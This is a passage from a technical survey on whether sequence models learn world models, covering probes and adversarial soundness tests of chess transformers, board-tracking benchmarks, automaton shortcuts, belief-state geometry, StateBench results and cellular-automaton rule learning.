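To test whether the model used this board, Karvonen found a piece that it was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. He then checked whether the model's moves were legal on a board without the piece. With the edit, 92% were legal, compared with about 41% without it. An edit that only made the model less likely to move that piece would also raise this score. But only 85% of the edited model's moves were legal on the original board, partly because it sometimes moved another piece onto the erased piece's square, as one would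 expect if it treated the square as empty.

The model trained on human games also learned about the players' skill. A probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. When games began with 20 random moves, the model's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish fell from 70% to 17%, but adding a "high skill" vector to its activations raised it to 43%. Much of the drop therefore came from predicting the moves of weak players, so a fall in playing strength is poor evidence that a model has lost track of the board. Illegal moves are better evidence because even weak players on Lichess don't make them.

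### Soundness and five opponents

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, András Balogh and Márk Jelasity set out to find illegal moves by searching for them. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal history from which the game can continue:

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal history s with W(s) ≠ ∅

Here m(s) is the model's choice and W(s) is the set of legal continuations. Soundness is weaker than the condition Vafa and colleagues defined, which requires a model to recover every legal sequence. A model that produced only one legal move in each position would still be sound. Soundness is also a more realistic target, because generating only valid sequences is possible in principle, whereas no method can learn every regular language exactly from example sequences alone. It needs no probability threshold, and a single counterexample disproves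 it.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by Stockfish against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. No game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move.

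The first objective is ordinary next-token training. The second replaces the single correct token with an equal probability for every legal token, which lets the model learn the difference between a bad move and an illegal one. The other two each add a linear board probe to one of the first two objectives and train the probe and the model together.

Each model played Black from 1,000 openings, taken from the first ten moves of games in its own training data. It always chose its most probable token. White was one of five programs, all restricted to legal moves:

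- One chose at random.
- One played the move that the model itself considered most probable.
- One played the move that the model considered least probable, as in the adversarial detours on the street map.
- One played the move that caused the largest error in a board probe.
- One searched for the move most likely to draw an illegal reply.

The last program tries every legal move a in turn, feeds the history s and the move a to the model, and records the highest probability that the model gives to any illegal reply b. It then plays the move for which this number is highest:

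a* = argmax over legal a of [ max over illegal b of M(b | s, a) ]

The table shows how often four of the models failed, all of them trained on the next token.

| White's choice of move | 500,000 random games | 2 million random games | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95% | 85% | 67% | 11% |
| Model's most probable | 42% | 41% | 17% | 29% |
| Model's least probable | 95% | 84% | 52% | 7% |
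| Largest probe error | 89% | 78% | 54% | 6% |
| Search for an illegal reply | over 99% | over 99% | 97% | 38–39% |

More data helped, but none of the 24 models was sound. The search was always the most effective strategy for inducing illegal moves, usually by a wide margin, and the detour strategy did about as well as random play. A model can therefore pass a detour test and still be easy to lead into an illegal move.

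### What 99.8% legality allows

On ordinary test games, the models trained on the three largest datasets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. The longest training games have 75 moves per side. If a model is right 99.8% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets through 75 moves without an illegal one is

0.998⁷⁵ ≈ 0.86

About one such game in seven would contain an illegal move. The next-token model trained on 10 million random games made legal moves 99.86% of the time, which by the same calculation implies an illegal move in 10% of games. Against a random opponent, it made one in 9% of games. Its total failure rate was 67%. In 16% of games it wrongly predicted that the game was over, and most of the remaining failures were probably malformed moves produced after the game had passed the longest length in its training data.

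A search has many more chances to find an error. Suppose White has 30 legal moves at each turn and looks at the model's reply to all of them. Over 75 turns, that makes 2,250 replies, and the chance that all of them are legal is

0.9986²²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.04

This rough estimate implies failure in 96% of games, close to the 97% that Balogh and Jelasity found. It also implies that White would need about 24 turns on average, and the real games lasted about 26. The match is partly luck, because errors are not independent and about half of the real failures were wrongly predicted endings. Still, the estimate shows that a 97% failure rate doesn't require badly mistaken rules, because rare errors scattered among the legal positions would be enough if an opponent can look for them.

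The kinds of error give some idea of what the models lack. The most common errors included choosing a piece that couldn't move, for instance because it was blocked or because the model had to deal with a check. Models trained on random games had most trouble with king moves. To tell whether a king can move safely, a model has to consider every opposing piece that might attack the new square, so it could fail by misrepresenting either the board or the rules. Trying to move a piece from an empty square would be clearer evidence that the model had misrepresented the board.

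### Human games and random openings

The model trained on human games looks much sounder in the table partly because its games were short. Against a random opponent, they lasted an average of 50 moves after the opening, compared with 107 for the model trained on 10 million random games. This is probably because a model that imitates human play soon checkmates an opponent that moves at random. Per move, the two models were about equally reliable, each making an illegal move roughly once every 500 to 600 turns.

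Always choosing the most probable token also helps models trained on human games avoid illegal moves. A model trained on random games spreads its probability over all the legal moves, so an illegal move needs only a slightly higher probability to come first. A model trained on human games usually gives a few moves high probability, and an illegal move has to beat those. When Balogh and Jelasity instead sampled from the four most probable tokens, the search made the human-game model play an illegal move 65% of the time. A version of the search that maximised the total probability of all illegal replies succeeded in 48% of games even when the model played its most probable token.

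Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model was relying on familiar positions, which good moves tend to lead back to. So they replaced the opening with random legal moves that did not occur in the training data.

| White's choice of move | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |
| Model's most probable | 29% | 20% | 24% | 35% |
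| Search for an illegal reply | 38–39% | 67% | 79% | 86% |

The search succeeded more often as the random opening grew longer, as expected if the model relied on a shortcut tied to human play. If it had learned rules that work in every position, random openings should have made much less difference. The exception was playing the model's own most probable moves for White, which caused fewer failures after 20 random moves than after a familiar opening. About three quarters of the failures after familiar openings were wrongly predicted endings. These are partly an artefact of the scoring, because 70% of the Lichess games end early, mostly by resignation or an agreed draw. The test counts a predicted resignation as a failure even though the model may be predicting its data correctly.

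These results are mixed on whether random games teach chess better than human games. Even after 60 random moves, the human-game model failed less often against four of the five opponents than the model trained on 10 million random games did from its familiar openings. The exception was the opponent that played the moves the model itself ranked highest. The random-game models did better on another measure, the overlap between the legal moves and the moves to which a model gives more than a minimal probability. They had learned more about which moves are legal, but the human-game model was usually better at picking a single legal move against these opponents. In the taxi-route and Othello tests, models trained on random data did better more consistently, but those tests also resembled the random training data more closely.

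### Does the board in the last layer matter?

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board read by their probes has little causal influence on the model's moves. Part of their evidence is that the opponent attacking the probe made the probed board much less accurate but caused fewer illegal moves than the search did, and often fewer than random play.

They then compared two gradients at the last layer. One is the direction in which a small change in the activations would most increase the error in the next token, and the other is the direction that would most increase the error in the probed board. If the model used the probed board to choose its move, the two directions should overlap. Their average cosine similarity was between 0 and 0.034, so they were almost at right angles.

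The third piece of evidence comes from illegal moves made against the probe-attacking opponent. Only 14% of these moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read for the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, and 19% for the human-game model. In most cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out the move that the model made. The paper's text once describes these shares the other way round, but that reading would contradict its argument. When the probe was trained together with the model, the boards read from the largest random-game and human-game models became almost perfect, but the models failed nearly as often as before.

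This seems to conflict with Karvonen's successful edits, and with similar interventions on Othello models. The likely explanation is the choice of layer. Karvonen edited his eight-layer model at one layer at a time and measured how often its moves were legal on the changed board:

| Layer edited | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal on the changed board | 8% | 23% | 48% | 73% | 86% | 77% | 57% | 43% |

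With no edit, the figure was 41%. Changing the board in the fifth layer therefore had a large effect, while changing it in the last layer had almost none. The last-layer change probably comes after the model has already worked out its move, as with the late-layer edits in Othello.

Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only this last layer. Their results are good evidence that the board found there doesn't guide the move, but they can't show that the middle layers ignore the board. A joint probe has a similar weakness, because training can satisfy it by storing an accurate board in directions that the move prediction never uses. This is apparently what happened. Attaching the probe to a middle layer would be a better test of whether board supervision helps, because later layers could then use what it adds.

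The choice of architecture is less of a problem than the choice of layer. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the games with 24 LLaMA models, which use a more recent transformer design, and none was sound either. The search defeated the model trained on human games in 66% of games from familiar openings. But all 48 models are transformers of about the same size, so the experiments don't show how soundness changes with scale.

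### Games longer than the training data

Many models broke down suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data. This was most obvious in models trained on large datasets to give every legal move the same probability. The version trained on human games chose legal moves 99.98% of the time on test games, but it failed in 91% of games against a random opponent. Only 15% of the games ended with an illegal move and 2% with a wrongly predicted ending, so most of the failures were probably breakdowns past 150 moves. This model does not favor winning moves, and its games lasted 132 moves on average.

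Balogh and Jelasity take the breakdown as evidence that the models don't use an abstract board independent of game length. That conclusion is too strong for the GPT-2 design they used, which has a separate learned vector for each place in the sequence. The vectors for places beyond the longest training game are never trained, so a model with an accurate board could fail there because its input includes untrained vectors. The LLaMA models represent position by rotating the vectors inside the attention module, and some of them could still make legal moves after move 150, especially when trained on all the legal moves. But the LLaMA models were also noticeably less reliable past that point, so untrained position vectors can't be the whole explanation.

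General language models also fail to keep a coherent state over long games, according to *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), which compares the legal moves in the position a model predicts with those in the true position.

### Reconstructing the exact position

A model can make an illegal move because it tracks the board incorrectly or because it applies the rules incorrectly. *Chess-World-Model*, a benchmark by Benjamin Walker and Terry Lyons (2026), isolates the first problem by training models to output the position. After every move, a model has to give the contents of all 64 squares, whose turn it is, the castling rights and other special rules, and two move counters. An answer is correct only if every item is right. This supervised training on the true state teaches models to track the board much more directly than next-token training does.

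Walker and Lyons trained transformers and three types of recurrent network on about 10 million human games. Recurrent networks update a fixed-size memory after each move. They tested the models on new human games and on random legal games, both at full length and cut to the lengths of the human games. The table gives the results for the largest models, with 35 to 43 million parameters.

| Architecture | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length | Squares only, random games, full length |
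|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% | 81.25% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% | 84.97% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% | 92.08% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% | 87.44% |

The models seem to have learned ways of updating the board that work for the positions people reach and are less reliable elsewhere. The transformer got about one position in 2,500 wrong on human games, compared with one in 38 on random games of the same length. It tracked 99.6% of the human games without an error, but only 77% of the random ones. Scores on human games stayed above 99.9% even for positions that never occurred in training, so memorised positions don't explain them. The drop on random games isn't due to unfamiliar tokens, since every move in those games also appears somewhere in the training data.

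Accuracy fell sharply as games got longer. The human games in the test last 69 moves on average, and the full random games last 328. The transformer gave the exact state 99.99% of the time over the first 20 moves of a random game, but this fell to 73% around move 250, 38% around move 330 and almost zero around move 410. Even then, 96% of the individual items were correct. Some of the errors are in the move counters, which reach values seldom seen in human games. Gated DeltaNet's low score comes largely from these counter errors, since it got all the squares right more often than the transformer did.

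The recurrent networks were clearly more accurate at small sizes. With two layers, the transformer exactly reconstructed 74% of positions in human games, while the recurrent networks reconstructed between 97% and 99%. As the models grew, the gap nearly disappeared on human games, but on random games of the same length the best recurrent network still made fewer than half as many errors as the transformer.

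Rules may transfer better than board tracking does. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer that consistently chose valid moves in situations very unlike its training data. They also tested it on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. A list of moves doesn't reveal where the pieces began, so the model must have received the position in some form for that test. If it received the position throughout, its results fit well with those of the other studies, since a transformer could apply the rules of chess to unfamiliar boards and still make illegal moves when it has to work out the board from a long and unusual game.

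## Small automata: counting, permutations and hidden states

In a world with only a few states, researchers can list the possible methods of tracking the state in advance and check which one a trained network uses. Nobody can follow every step a transformer takes to work out a chess position. The simplest small world is parity, where the tokens are 0 and 1 and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

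### Parity, one bit at a time or all at once

There are two ways to find the parity of the sequence 101101:

| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1: flip the last answer at each 1 | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even |
| Method 2: count the 1s so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Method 2: remainder after dividing by 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Flipping updates a single bit of memory at every token, as a recurrent network does. A transformer would need about one layer per token to do the same, but it needs only one layer if it counts instead. An attention module that gives equal weight to all the tokens so far can compute their average, and hence the count, at every position at once. The multi-layer perceptron after it then turns the count into "even" or "odd".

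Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that every finite automaton has a parallel shortcut. The shortcut combines tokens instead of updating the state one token at a time. Each token acts as a function that maps every state to a next state, and applying two such functions in a row gives another function of the same kind. One layer can therefore combine neighbouring tokens into pairs, the next can combine pairs into fours, and so on. A sequence of 100 tokens needs about seven layers, because 2⁷ is 128.

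A transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate many automata on sequences of any length. Krohn and Rhodes proved in the 1960s that every automaton can be broken down into simple components. If these are all counters that wrap around, like parity, or memory cells that tokens can overwrite, the automaton is called solvable and a fixed number of layers is enough. An automaton that tracks the order of five objects as they are shuffled has another kind of component, so the number of layers has to grow with the length of the sequence, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

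Simple counting fails in the solvable case of a marker on a line between two walls, because a step into a wall leaves the marker where it is and shouldn't count. The parallel solution finds the last time the marker was at a wall and counts from there. Liu and colleagues found attention heads in a trained network that picked out exactly those moments.

### Exact in theory, brittle after training

These constructions are correct for every sequence of the length they are built for. To test whether training produces anything like them, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with between 1 and 16 layers on 19 automata. The models had to output the state after every token of a random 100-token sequence. This is easier than next-token training because the model receives the true state as its target. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. The models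 can't have memorised the answers, since they were trained on at most a million of at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. Training was unstable, though, and accuracy sometimes fell as it continued.

The models also reached 99.6% to 100% accuracy on five tasks where the targets revealed only part of the state, such as whether the marker was at a wall. This is closer to next-token training, where the legal moves also reveal only part of the state. But when the researchers hid the targets at most positions, the transformers could fail to learn five-object shuffles, while LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, still learned them.

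The larger weakness appeared out of distribution. The parity models were trained on sequences in which each token was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and their accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from half. The counting method explains why. About 96% of random 100-bit sequences contain between 40 and 60 ones, and a sequence with 90 ones practically never occurs. If the network has to learn separately whether each count is odd or even, it has no examples to learn from for a count of 90. When Liu and colleagues compared accuracy across counts, the errors were at the counts that were rare in training.

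Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that the model had seen the later ones, helped but didn't solve the problem. LSTMs had perfect accuracy on both tests, as did transformers that learned to write out the state after each token and to attend mainly to recent tokens, which makes them update the state step by step.

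An exact parallel shortcut doesn't make a model less faithful, but a partly learned one can. Parity has only two states, while a model that computes it by counting passes through as many as a hundred counts and needs training examples for all of them. Where those examples are missing, the model has a shortcut in the harmful sense.

### Shuffling three or five objects

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) worked out which parallel method language models use to track permutations. Each token reshuffles three or five objects, and the state is their current order, which is one of 6 for three objects and one of 120 for five. The five-object version is a useful test case because researchers can translate the problem of tracking any finite automaton into it.

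Most of the experiments started with Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned it on 900,000 sequences of 100 shuffles to output the order of the items after each shuffle, so they again trained the model directly on the state. The fine-tuned models learned one of two methods.

The associative algorithm is the pairing method described above. Each position holds the combined effect of the last two shuffles after one layer, the last four after two layers, and more than a hundred after seven. The model can find the final order without working out what the order was after the first few shuffles.

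The parity-associative algorithm first computes the parity of the final order. Every shuffle amounts to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and the final parity depends only on how many shuffles are odd. A few early layers can count the odd shuffles, just as they would count 1s in a bit string. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders, and a version of the pairing method then picks one of the rest.

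Li and colleagues told the methods apart by activation patching, which is a type of intervention:

1. Run the model on a sequence and save its activations.
2. Change the first shuffle and run the model again, so that it gives a different final order.
3. During the second run, replace the activations at the first few positions of one layer with the saved ones, and see whether the original answer returns.

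In the earliest layers, replacing a short stretch at the start is enough to restore the answer, because the effect of the changed shuffle hasn't spread further. With the associative algorithm, the effect reaches about twice as far after each layer, so the stretch to replace roughly doubles. In a model that computes parity first, information about parity reaches the end of the sequence within a few layers. After that, replacing the same stretch restores everything about the answer except its parity, so the model gives an order of the wrong parity. The researchers saw this in roughly the middle layers of some models.

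Linear probes split the models into the same two groups. They could recover the parity of the order from fairly early layers in one group, but only from the last layer or not at all in the other. None of the models seemed to update the order step by step. Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a model fully implements it.

Both groups were accurate up to roughly the training length and then failed abruptly, though the associative models usually stayed accurate for longer. In the parity-first models, the parity stayed correct for a while after the order had gone wrong, so the second stage was more fragile than the counting.

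The choice of method depended mainly on the architecture and on what the model had learned before:

| Model | Method learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, with or without earlier training on text | about half each |
| Pythia, with earlier training on text | mostly associative |
| Pythia, from random parameters | mostly parity first |
| Either, first trained on artificial documents with topics | associative |
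| Either, first trained to predict parity | parity first |

Size made little difference, and changing the order of the training examples was sometimes enough to switch the method. Li and colleagues also made artificial documents out of the tokens for three-object shuffles. Each document favoured certain tokens, as an article about football favours certain words. Next-token training on these documents taught the models nothing about how shuffles combine, yet it always led to the more robust method. Training on random tokens had no effect.

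### When an observer can't be sure of the state

A list of shuffles determines the resulting order exactly. But when part of a process is hidden, an observer can at best assign a probability to each possible state, and this set of probabilities is called a belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether next-token training leads a transformer to represent these belief states.

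One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the pattern has to work out where it is from the tokens. The rule for updating a belief η after seeing token x is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while producing x. The denominator adds up the results, so that dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Applying the rule gives:

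| Tokens seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Three of these beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. A model that grouped histories by their next-token probabilities would merge all three.

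In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states that produces the tokens A, B and C. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise in this process form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer on the tokens and fitted a linear regression from the 64 activations at its last layer to the correct beliefs. The regression reproduced the fractal. When they fitted it to only 20% of the inputs, it still reproduced the fractal on the rest, but when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, it produced a single blob. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it didn't come from the architecture.

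A second process produces two random bits followed by a bit that is 1 if the two differ. It has 36 possible belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. The activations of all the layers together contained the full set of beliefs, but those of the last layer alone did not. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between their representations, compared with 31% for distances between next-token predictions. The transformer kept information about the more distant future and dropped some of it just before the output, where only the next token matters. The regressions don't show whether the model uses this information.

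### Two kinds of network, one prediction

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares how transformers and recurrent networks organise the same state. A walker starts at the centre of a square grid and takes 20 steps. In one version it must return to the start, in another it must finish at either of two end points, and in a third it must return to the start while avoiding obstacles. The odds of each move depend only on the walker's position and the number of steps left. For example, a walker four squares to the right of its goal with four steps left must move left each time.

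The transformers had one or two layers and saw up to seven moves before predicting the next. They predicted optimally, using a method similar to the counting shortcut for parity. An attention head averaged the moves so far almost evenly. Because the model represented left and right as opposites, and likewise up and down, the average gave x/t and y/t, where (x, y) is the position and t is the number of moves. Together with log t, these two numbers accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations just after attention. Those activations were similar in networks trained on different versions of the task, and later layers turned them into the move probabilities for each version.

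Sixty recurrent networks predicted the moves equally well. Linear probes could also read the position and time from their activations, but these quantities accounted for only part of what the networks stored. The networks mixed them with other information and, unlike the transformer, had no separate stage for the position. Networks that predict equally well and track the same state can therefore represent it differently.

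In the version with obstacles, three squares have the same probabilities for the next move but different probabilities for later moves. The transformers still distinguished these squares. A recurrent network must keep this distinction because it has no access to earlier moves, whereas a transformer could recompute its position from them at every step. The transformers apparently keep it because averaging the moves gives the position with almost no extra computation.

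The study did not test the networks out of distribution. There are also at most 21,844 different histories of up to seven moves, so optimal predictions are weaker evidence that the networks learned a general rule than they would be with 100-token sequences.

### Where the training signal for unneeded features comes from

Rofin and colleagues tested why next-token training produces features that aren't needed to predict the next token. They blocked pre-caching by stopping errors at later positions from changing the activations at earlier ones, and blocked circuit sharing by using separate parameters for the first and second parts of a sequence.

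In one task, the first part of each sequence is random, and the second part consists of whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the first. To solve it, a model must detect during the first part when the preceding token was "A", even though this doesn't help predict the next random token. Models without pre-caching, which means computing information for later predictions, never learned the task. Blocking either route made the feature harder to read with linear probes, and it was weakest with both blocked.

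The same researchers then divided Othello board squares into those that affect which moves are legal next and those that don't. Probes read the relevant squares better at every layer, and the gap widened in deeper layers. By tracing each training step, they estimated how much each route had contributed. The signal from the immediate next move helped the model represent the relevant squares but had no clear effect on the others. Circuit sharing helped with both kinds, while pre-caching clearly helped only with the other squares. This explains why Othello models represent the whole board to some extent but represent the squares relevant to the next move better.

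Pre-caching also matters for ordinary text. Small models trained on children's stories had an average loss of 3.29 without it and 2.53 with it. Yet probes recovered nearly all the grammatical features tested, such as parts of speech, about equally well from both kinds of model. Models seem to learn simple grammar from the next-word signal alone, but to need more than that to tell a coherent story.

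### Positions on a line

A model can represent a distinction without generalising by it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this with the inductive bias probe on lines of two to five positions, after training each network on 10 million tokens of random legal moves. All the networks did well on very short lines, and their scores fell as positions were added. The transformer was consistently the worst. These are the rescaled scores for five positions, where 1 is perfect:

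| Network | Respecting state, untrained | Respecting state, trained | Distinguishing state, untrained | Distinguishing state, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Mamba | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Next-token training improved every score except the transformer's score for distinguishing positions, which fell by an amount small enough to be chance. The trained transformer still treated histories differently much of the time when they ended at the same position.

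This is surprising because the task is easy for a transformer. The training data contain no steps into a wall, so the position is always 1 plus the number of steps right minus the number of steps left. The grid walkers suggest a possible reason. If attention averages the moves, a marker two steps from the start is represented by 2/4, or 0.5, after four moves and by 2/100, or 0.02, after a hundred. Later layers can correct for the number of moves when predicting the next one, but a copy fine-tuned on 100 labelled histories might not learn that both values mean the same place. A recurrent network carries its state forward, so it is more likely to store a position in the same form at any time. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it can't confirm this explanation.

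Every kind of network was also worse at separating positions with the same legal moves than positions with different ones. The transformer scored 0.63 on the former and 0.71 on the latter. As with the Othello boards, the cause could be next-token coarsening, or it could simply be that positions with the same legal moves are more similar. The three middle positions, which share their legal moves, are on average 1.3 steps apart, while all other pairs average 2.3.

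### Seating puzzles and current language models

The researchers who tested the taxi-route models also gave seating puzzles to general language models. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "A is in seat 1" narrow down who sits where. The state is the set of arrangements still possible, much like a belief state without the probabilities. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2, C is in seat 3" lead to the same state, so the same further statements are consistent with both.

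| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 (turbo) | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed all three seats. But its compression score was only 0.21, so for two equivalent lists of statements, it usually gave different answers about which statements could come next. The results are from 2024, and all eight models are now obsolete.

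*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives a more current picture. Its test, StateBench, asks for the final values of several variables after between 8 and 64,000 assignments. The four levels follow the Krohn–Rhodes theory:

| Level | Example | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | let x = 4 | finding the value |
| Overwriting | x = 4, later x = 2 | finding the latest value |
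| Self-reference | x = x + 5 | adding up every change |
| Copying and swapping | x = y | following values from variable to variable |

The first two levels mostly require looking up the right line. Changing a value at a typical step would affect the final answer only 8% of the time, compared with about 75% on the two harder levels. Self-reference corresponds to the solvable automata, and copying and swapping includes five-object shuffles.

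Networks with 275 million parameters, trained on up to 256 assignments with a language-modelling objective, performed very differently depending on their architecture. Gated DeltaNet, a type of recurrent network, generalised perfectly to 64,000 assignments on the first three levels. It learned the hardest level at the training lengths, but its better version stayed reliable only up to about ten times those lengths. Transformers did well on the first two levels at the training lengths but became unreliable on longer sequences. They didn't fully learn the hardest level even at the training lengths. The same paper proves that an idealised transformer can solve any solvable tracking problem at any length, so the existence of a solution is again a poor guide to what training finds.

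The test also covered four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All did well on the two easier levels, but on the two harder ones their performance fell to chance once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. A short program could solve these problems exactly, so the weakness matters mainly when a model has to follow a long series of changes without one.

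Open models trained on general text scored very differently depending on how a problem was worded. StateBench presents each problem in six ways, including as computer code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms. Some small models scored almost perfectly on fixed values when the problem was a list of "magic numbers" hidden in an essay, but were near chance when the same problem was written as spreadsheet instructions. Models with 7 billion parameters were less sensitive to the wording, though they too did better on long sequences in the essay version. On the hardest level, every open model scored at chance for every length and wording.

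## Cellular automata: learning a local update rule

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each with a value such as 0 or 1. All the cells change at once, and each new value depends only on the old values of that cell and its neighbours. The model can see the state, but the rule is often hidden, unlike in a shuffling puzzle, where the rules are fixed and the model has to track a hidden state.

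In the simplest kind, an elementary cellular automaton, the cells form a row and each has one neighbour on either side. A cell and its two neighbours can form eight patterns, and a rule lists one output for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) gives the formula for one of them, Rule 30, as L ⊕ (C ∨ R). The new value is 1 if either the left cell is 1 or at least one of the other two is 1, but not both.

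| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule gets its number from the bottom row, since 00011110 is 30 in binary. Here are two steps on a row of seven cells whose ends are joined:

```
start    0 0 0 1 0 0 0
step 1   0 0 1 1 1 0 0
step 2   0 1 1 0 0 1 0
```

The middle cell becomes 0 at step 2 because it and both its neighbours were 1 at step 1.

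These rows show the output for every pattern except 101, so someone who didn't know the rule could infer most of it and predict the next row, 1 1 0 1 1 1 1. But that row contains 101, so they couldn't be certain of the row after it.

A model may have to apply a rule it learned in training, infer an unseen rule from example rows, or predict a row several steps ahead without the rows in between. When the rule varies between sequences, the state includes both the rule and the latest row, and a faithful world model has to get both right.

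### Inferring a rule and looking ahead

In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) tested how well transformers infer unseen rules and predict several steps ahead, using rows of 20 cells. Each new value depended on five cells rather than the three in a standard elementary automaton, which allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, rules. A four-layer transformer received ten rows produced by a random rule and had to predict a later one. It trained on 950,000 examples, none of which used the test rules. The model predicted the whole row at once, so this was not strictly next-token training.

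Ten rows are usually enough to reveal the rule. If the 32 patterns appeared at random, an observer would need about 32 × (ln 32 + 0.577) / 20 ≈ 6.5 rows to see them all. The model's accuracy leveled off at about eight rows. The table gives the share of cells the model predicted correctly.

| Training | Next row | One row skipped | Two or three rows skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the target row only | 0.96 | 0.80 | below 0.75 |
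| Predict the next four rows together | over 0.96 | 0.95 | about 0.75 |
| Predict the target row and the rule | over 0.96 | 0.91 | about 0.85 |
| Predict the target row, with the rule given | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | about 0.75 |

The 0.96 in the first row was a good early result for unseen rules, but if errors were independent, only 44% of rows would be entirely correct.

Skipping rows is hard because each predicted cell depends on more cells of the current row. A cell two steps ahead depends on nine of them, and a cell four steps ahead depends on 17. Seventeen cells can form 131,072 patterns, while ten rows of 20 cells contain at most 200 of those patterns. The model can't look up the answer in so short a history, so it has to infer the five-cell rule and apply it repeatedly.

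A few rules do have a parallel shortcut. Rule 150, for example, replaces each cell with the parity of that cell and its two immediate neighbors. Applying it twice gives the parity of the cell and the cells two places to its left and right, because the cells in between are counted twice and cancel. But few of Burtsev's billions of rules would have such a structure.

The model in the bottom row of the table received the rule, so it had all the information it needed. Yet with two or three rows skipped, it did worse than the model trained to output the rule, which had to infer it. Burtsev suggests that the model given the rule struggled to learn internal representations of the skipped rows. When trained to predict four rows together, models needed two layers to get the next row right, at least four layers for the second, seven for the third and ten for the fourth. All the models did better when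 they generated the rows one at a time and received each one as input for the next. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) later used hidden rules of this kind to compare how many steps ahead different architectures can predict.

Predicting later rows can also provide a training signal that the next row lacks. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* omits from the training loss every cell whose value comes from certain hidden patterns. A wrong guess for a hidden pattern still causes errors in visible cells from the second step onwards, so a model can in principle learn outputs it was never shown.

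### Getting all 512 cells right

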